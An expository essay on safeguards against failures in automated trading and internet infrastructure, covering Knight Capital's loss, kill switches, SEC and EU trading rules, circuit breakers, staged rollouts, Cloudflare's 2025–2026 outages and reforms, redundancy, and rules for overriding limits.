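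Knight's limits for its trading groups had a different gap, because they counted the shares a group had already traded but not its orders still waiting to trade. A fast router can have thousands of orders in the market when a limit trips, and those orders go on trading unless something cancels them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) therefore requires firms to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every market they are connected to.

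A kill switch cannot undo completed trades, and a firm that stops halfway through a hedge may be left with more risk than it started with. If the firm was a major supplier of bids, its exit also hurts other traders. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the same regulation, requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and to test their emergency arrangements every year. Cloudflare's December 2025 outage, which began when engineers used a kill switch on a type of rule it had never been tried on, shows why such tests are useful.

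Some systems cannot be switched off safely. Putting Patriot launchers on standby protected friendly aircraft but left the battery unable to stop incoming missiles.

### What the trading rules require

Before 2010, some American brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, with no automatic check. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) cites an estimate that this "naked" access accounted for 38% of daily share trading. It also gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

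Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight broke, requires brokers to check each order automatically before it reaches the market and block any that looks erroneous or would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself instead of relying on a customer's assurances. Its chief executive must certify them every year.

The SEC estimated that hardware and software would cost each broker an average of $16,000 initially and $20,500 a year afterwards. For 1,375 brokers, that is about $28 million a year, plus some 240,000 hours of staff time. Knight's loss alone would cover the yearly hardware and software bill for 16 years. But two commenters thought the estimates far too low, and said suitable systems would cost a firm more than $1 million or $2 million a year. If every broker paid $1 million, the total would be almost $1.4 billion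 a year and the benefit much less clear. The SEC replied that most brokers were already close to compliance, which kept the average down. It accepted that the checks would slow orders slightly, could reduce trading and might restrict some smaller firms.

The rule was already in force when Knight failed. In March 2012 its chief executive signed the yearly certificate, relying on similar declarations by eight senior employees in a report. According to the SEC, they all believed that Knight complied. Because of a drafting error that nobody noticed, the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying. A signed certificate is weak evidence that a limit works. A better test is to send the router an excessive order in a safe environment and see whether anything stops it.

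A separate American rule, Regulation SCI, requires exchanges, clearing houses and some other market operators to test their systems, maintain backups and report failures. In 2013, when the rule was still a proposal, WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* noted that several of Knight's failings resembled breaches of it, although it would not apply to brokers in general. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the rule to more firms, including the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025 (LexBlog, *SEC Announces Withdrawal of Proposed Rulemaking Actions*, 2025). A broker like Knight is therefore still subject mainly to the market access rule.

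The European Union's rules, which have applied since January 2018, are more specific. Firms that trade by algorithm must limit the price, value and size of orders, the number of messages they send, and how often a strategy can repeat itself without a person stepping in. National regulators reviewed these controls in 2024, following the 2022 crash in Nordic share prices to which Citigroup's mistaken order contributed. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had controls but that practice varied and was not always robust.

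The briefing is not binding, but it addresses several of the failures at Knight and Citigroup. Under its guidance, a block that a trader or trading desk can lift does not count as a hard limit, and traders must not be able to get around a hard limit by splitting a large order into small ones. When an algorithm does the splitting, the firm should check the original order, each small order and the running total, which Knight did not check.

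### Circuit breakers and the rush to sell

A circuit breaker can stop a whole market, including firms that have done nothing wrong. The five-second pause in futures trading in 2010 seemed to work very well, but it was a single event, and something else may explain its apparent success. Later pauses on exchanges have had mixed results.

For individual American shares and funds, exchanges set a price band around the average of the previous five minutes, typically 5% above and below it for widely traded shares. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. On August 24, 2015, American markets opened sharply lower after a steep fall in Chinese shares. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses that day in 471 securities, an average of 2.7 each.

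Exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share, had the worst trouble. Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. That morning many of the underlying shares had not opened or had paused, so traders could not work out what a fund was worth or hedge a purchase. Two funds that tracked the S&P 500 index fell by about 8% and 26% at their lowest points, though they held nearly the same shares. Some price bands were also based on distorted prices after a pause, so a fund could be paused again while its price was recovering.

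The 2015 failures came more from how trading restarted than from the decision to pause it, and the exchanges responded by changing the restart process. A paused security now stays closed until its main exchange has held a reopening auction. If buyers and sellers cannot agree on a price, the auction gradually widens the range of prices it accepts.

A different breaker stops all American share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% breaker tripped on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group set up by the exchanges concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

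The closing prices support a more modest conclusion, because the index fell further after the halt on three of the four days. It closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%. The decline never reached 13%, though, and trading resumed in good order each time. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts, and the exchanges were assessing their own safeguard.

Economists have long worried that the prospect of a trading halt may speed up the fall in prices that the halt is meant to interrupt. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) set out the theory. Others call this a magnet effect, because the price seems drawn to the threshold that triggers the halt. Suppose an investor in a falling market would lose 1% by selling immediately at a poor price, but 4% if a halt prevented a later sale. The investor should sell immediately once the chance of a halt exceeds 1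 in 4. That sale lowers the price and makes a halt more likely, which gives the next investor more reason to sell.

In January 2016, a new circuit breaker in China may have accelerated the kind of market fall it was meant to limit. It paused trading for 15 minutes when the main index had fallen 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. On January 4, its first day, the index fell 5%, then reached 7% within minutes of reopening. On January 7 the market closed less than half an hour after opening, and the authorities suspended the breaker after four days of use. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States, and the second kept investors from trading until the next day. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how the prospect of a halt can make prices more volatile as the market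 nears the threshold. Chinese investors also had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency, so prices might have fallen without the breaker, though perhaps more slowly.

Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied daily price limits on the Taiwan Stock Exchange and found that prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit. They found only weak evidence of the same effect near the lower limit, where panic selling would show up. Hautsch and Horvath examined pauses in individual Nasdaq shares in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019). They found that traders changed their behavior when they expected a pause. The pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders settle on a sound price, but volatility and the gap between bids and offers increased afterward.

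On this evidence, a pause is better at correcting a mistaken price than at calming people who have good reason to sell. It also needs widely spaced thresholds and a reliable restart. PostTrade 360's *ESMA finalises MiFIR standards on volume cap, SIs and circuit breakers* reports that ESMA sent a draft standard to the European Commission for approval. The standard would have exchanges consider volatility, how easily an instrument trades and the depth of the order book when setting circuit breakers, and disclose more about those settings.

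### Staged rollout and its blind spot

Pauses and output limits act after an error has entered live use, while a staged rollout limits how many units receive it. Suppose a company with 10,000 machines installs a change on 1% of them immediately, then raises the total to 10% at 30 minutes and 50% at 60 minutes. A fault appears 40 minutes after installation, and staff notice it ten minutes later.

The first 100 machines fail at minute 40, and staff stop the rollout at minute 50. By then 1,000 machines have the change, compared with 10,000 if the company had updated them all together. The 900 machines in the second group will not fail until minute 70, so staff have 20 minutes to remove the change from them. In general, if S(t) is the number of machines changed by time t, the fault reaches

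S(delay before it appears + time to notice it)

If the delay were 55 minutes instead of 40, staff would notice the fault at minute 65, when it would have reached 5,000 machines. Each stage therefore has to last long enough for staff to notice the faults it is supposed to reveal.

A small first stage can also miss a rare fault. If a change crashes one machine in 200, the chance that none of the first 100 machines crashes is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. With 1,000 machines, the chance falls below 1%. A larger first stage would catch more faults but expose more machines to them.

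The calculation measures the time to failure from when each machine installs the change, so it doesn't hold if a later event activates every copy at once. Suppose all 10,000 machines have the change by the end of the first day, and the fault depends on a kind of order that first arrives on day five. Installing the change on some machines earlier doesn't reveal the fault, and all 10,000 fail in the same minute. Staged rollouts failed to catch the problems with Knight's flag and Google's blank quota policy for this reason.

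Engineers can reduce this risk by staging the event that activates the code as well as the code itself. Knight could have sent the first new orders through one server and watched the result before using the others. Engineers can't stage events outside the operator's control, such as a date or a sudden surge in traffic, so they have to simulate them beforehand.

Waiting has a price when the change is urgent. If the company in the example updates its last 5,000 machines at 90 minutes, the average machine waits about 72 minutes longer than it would in an immediate rollout. Let u be the harm per machine per minute of waiting, f the chance that the change contains the fault, and L the loss on each machine the fault reaches. Staging spares 9,000 machines from the fault, so it is worthwhile when

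9,000fL > 10,000 × 72u, or fL > 80u

If 1 change in 100 contains such a fault and it costs $50 a machine, then fL is 50 cents, and staging is worthwhile unless each minute of delay costs more than about 0.6 cents per machine. Delaying an ordinary improvement will cost much less than that. Delaying a fix for a weakness that attackers are already exploiting may cost more, although even then a stage of a few minutes could catch the faults that appear immediately.

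### Cloudflare's reforms

After its two outages in late 2025, Cloudflare stopped the practice of sending most of its own configuration changes to its whole network within seconds. In a post dated May 1, 2026, Cloudflare describes a new component called Snapstone, which packages a setting or data file, releases it gradually, monitors the results and automatically reverses the release if they get worse. Its teams could already do this before Snapstone, but it took a lot of work and they did it inconsistently.

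Cloudflare also changed its programs to keep the last working configuration when they receive input they cannot use, an approach the company calls "failing stale." If there is no such configuration, a program either lets traffic through without the feature ("fail open") or blocks it ("fail closed"). Most sites are better off letting bots through for an hour than being offline, but the choice is harder for a product that blocks attacks, because failing open removes the protection customers are paying for.

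Cloudflare is also dividing its services into independent copies for different groups of customers. Changes to Workers, its service for running customers' programs, and any faults in those changes, reach non-paying customers before paying ones. Cloudflare started this process more than 50 times in one week, so gradual releases can still be frequent.

The reforms are broader than Knight's response to its 2011 loss, since engineers can add any type of configuration to Snapstone, but someone still has to recognize that a type is dangerous and add it. Snapstone is also a new shared decision point, so a fault in its health checks could let through bad changes of every kind.

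Cloudflare claims that this work would have prevented both outages. That is plausible, but the company designed the reforms with those outages in mind, so preventing them is an easy test. The same is true of its new written coding rules, which AI reviewers apply to every proposed change. For example, one rule bans the shortcut that crashed the bot-scoring program in November. A fault that nobody anticipated would be a better test.

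Cloudflare had not finished its safeguards by February 20, 2026, when the reform program's new task for removing customers' internet addresses deleted some that were still in use. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) traces the error to a value the task left empty in its request. The server ignored the empty value and returned all 4,306 customer-owned address blocks, which the task started deleting. Engineers had tested the steps a customer would take but not a task that ran without customer input, and their test data did not reveal the problem.

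The task had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. At that rate, roughly 22 a minute, it would have needed more than three hours to withdraw every block on its list. The slow pace gave staff time to act. Cloudflare now plans a circuit breaker that stops withdrawals when they are too fast or too widespread. A threshold of 50 blocks would have triggered it in a little over two minutes. Customers sometimes withdraw addresses on purpose, so the threshold would need to allow for a large customer leaving.

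### Second people, separate sensors and isolated cells

The American armed forces have long used two-person rules for nuclear weapons. Nobody may work alone on a weapon, and each member of the pair must know enough to recognize when the other takes a wrong or unauthorized step. In a missile control center, two officers must turn keys at nearly the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule protects well against one person acting alone, but less well against a mistake that both people share, such as believing a false order.

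After their failures, Hawaii's emergency agency and the New York Stock Exchange adopted two-person rules. These rules address errors that one person could make alone, so a second person could well have stopped them.

The benefit of a second person in routine work is less certain. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched about 300 nurses in a children's hospital give more than 5,000 doses of medicine. Where hospital policy required a second nurse to check the dose, they found no significant difference in errors between doses that were double-checked and doses that were not. In nearly all the checks, the first nurse had "primed" the second by telling them what to expect, and a person who starts from someone else's answer is likely to repeat it.

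The same is true of sensors and backup machines. Suppose each of two sensors gives a false reading 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are wrong together once in 10,000 readings. Now suppose that a tenth of their failures come from something they share, such as a power supply or a line of software. Writing β for that fraction and p for the failure rate, the chance that both are wrong is

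βp + [(1 − β)p]² = 0.1% + 0.008% ≈ 0.11%

or about 11 times as high. A third sensor of the same kind would reduce it only to 0.10%, since the shared cause would affect that one too. Spending the money on a different type of sensor, with a smaller β, would do far more good. At Google's London site in 2026, the standby power controller used the same logic and readings as the main one, so for that fault β was effectively 1.

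Requiring agreement also makes a system more likely to miss a real event. If each sensor misses 2% of real attacks, a system that needs both to agree misses about 4%. Three independent sensors with a majority vote miss about 0.12%, but they cost 50% more than two and raise the false alarm rate from 0.01% to about 0.03%.

An operator can divide customers among isolated cells, which are independent copies of a service, so that a fault in one of 100 equal cells affects 1% of customers. The main drawback is that cells need more spare capacity. Suppose a service receives an average of 10,000 requests a second, arriving at random, and needs enough capacity for three standard deviations above the average. One large pool needs capacity for about 10,300 requests a second. Each of 100 cells averages 100 requests a second with a standard deviation of 10, so it needs capacity for 130. Together the cells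 need capacity for 13,000, or 26% more than the single pool.

Cells protect against a wrong setting only if they do not all receive it. If one control plane sends the same faulty file to every cell within seconds, the cells will fail together despite the barriers between them and the 26% more machines the operator has paid for. Cells and staged rollout therefore need to be used together, as they are in Cloudflare's customer groups.

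### When a backup adds danger

Scott Sagan, who had studied the false missile warnings, examined whether extra guards make nuclear facilities safer. His paper, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), identifies three ways that backup protection can reduce safety.

An extra component can itself cause a disaster. One of Sagan's examples is aircraft engines. A third engine helps if another stops, but it is also one more engine that could explode and destroy the aircraft. Additional guards likewise increase the chance that one of them is a thief or a saboteur. Suppose each backup fails with probability p, independently of the others, and has a small probability q of wrecking the whole system. With n of them, the chance of disaster is approximately

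pⁿ + nq

With p at 1% and q at 1 in 100,000, the risk is about 1% for one component, 0.012% for two and 0.003% for three. A fourth raises the risk to 0.004%, because the first three already prevent almost all the failures it could prevent.

People may also work less carefully when they know somebody else is checking, which Sagan calls social shirking. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 90% of errors. If two reviewers each catch only 65%, together they miss 0.35², or 12%, of the errors, compared with 10% for the single reviewer. To match the single reviewer, each must catch at least 68%.

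The third danger is overcompensation, in which an organization takes more risks because it trusts the backup. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets. Managers kept flying partly because each joint had a second seal. In the cold on the morning of Challenger's last launch, both seals in one joint failed. A company with automatic rollback, such as Cloudflare, could make a similar mistake by reviewing its changes less carefully.

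Some backups are worth having even if Sagan is right. The first one in the example cut the risk by a factor of more than 80, and many operators have no truly independent backup. His argument is a reason to stop adding identical protections and to check whether people behave differently once a protection is in place.

### Overrides with conditions

No limit suits every situation, so operators need a way to lift one. During Amazon's 2025 outage, engineers were right to switch off a health check that was removing good servers. But at Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, an employee could lift a safeguard alone or leave it loosened for years.

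The European trading regulation allows a firm to send an order that its checks have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk management staff must verify the order, and a designated person must authorize it. ESMA adds that firms should have a written procedure for such cases. For monitoring, it does not consider the head of a trading desk independent, because the traders' results are also the head's. It also does not consider technology staff independent if they lack the standing to challenge a trader.

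Getting a second person's approval takes too long for decisions that must be made in seconds. It also works badly when requests are frequent, because someone who approves 50 a day will soon approve them by habit, just as traders click through warnings. For minor warnings, ESMA recommends making the trader do something active, such as entering the order's details again. That would probably catch a typing slip, but Citigroup's trader might have typed 58 million into the same wrong field twice. Asking for the order's value in dollars, in a separate box, would have tested whether the order in the system matched the one the trader intended.

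Automatic expiry deals with forgotten overrides. When Citigroup raised its price limit in March 2020, the change had no end date and lasted more than two years. If it had expired every 30 days, staff would have had to renew it about 25 times, and each time they could have checked whether markets were still unusual. However, an expiry that tightens a limit in the middle of a volatile day may block sound orders, so it is safer to schedule the change for when the market is closed and warn people beforehand.

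A visible record shows colleagues that a safeguard is off and lets managers see which safeguards people keep lifting. ESMA expects firms to count how often each control trips and to use those counts when reviewing its settings. A limit that trips every day on good orders is probably too tight. It is riskier to conclude that overrides are safe because a run of them did no harm, since such a run proves little about rare disasters. If 1% of overrides were dangerous, 300 in a row would still pass without incident about 5% of the time. A 1% risk is far too high for an order that could lose $48 million.

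Staff must also be able to stop the system and restore it when their usual tools have failed. Before its reforms, Cloudflare gave emergency access to only a handful of people, and even they could reach few tools. Cloudflare says it has since built backup routes into 18 important services, and that more than 200 staff practiced using them on April 7, 2026. Every emergency route is also a possible way in for an attacker, which is presumably why the company had given access to so few people.

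Staff need to practice stopping a fault and restoring service separately. In Cloudflare's February outage, staff needed 50 minutes to stop the faulty task and more than four hours after that to restore every address. Tuber and Trumic explain that the task had left customers in different states. Most could reactivate their own addresses, but about 300 blocks of addresses had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services, and engineers had to resend those settings to every machine. Tuber and Trumic give the total as six hours and seven minutes, although their timeline adds up to an hour less. Cloudflare plans to keep snapshots of the working state so that it can restore one almost immediately. Drills should include such damage, since practicing only how to reinstall old software would not have prepared staff for it, or for the problem Knight discovered, that old software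 can be dangerous when it receives new orders.

Staff also need to know in advance when they are allowed to stop a system. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute. Suppose its technicians had expected to need ten minutes to find the cause, and that disconnecting the router for that long would have cost $1 million in lost business. Leaving a faulty router running would have cost $100 million, so they should have disconnected it as soon as they thought the chance of a serious fault was above 1%. At that threshold, almost every stop would be a false alarm. Technicians will stop the system that readily only if the firm has agreed beforehand that false alarms are acceptable and will not be punished.
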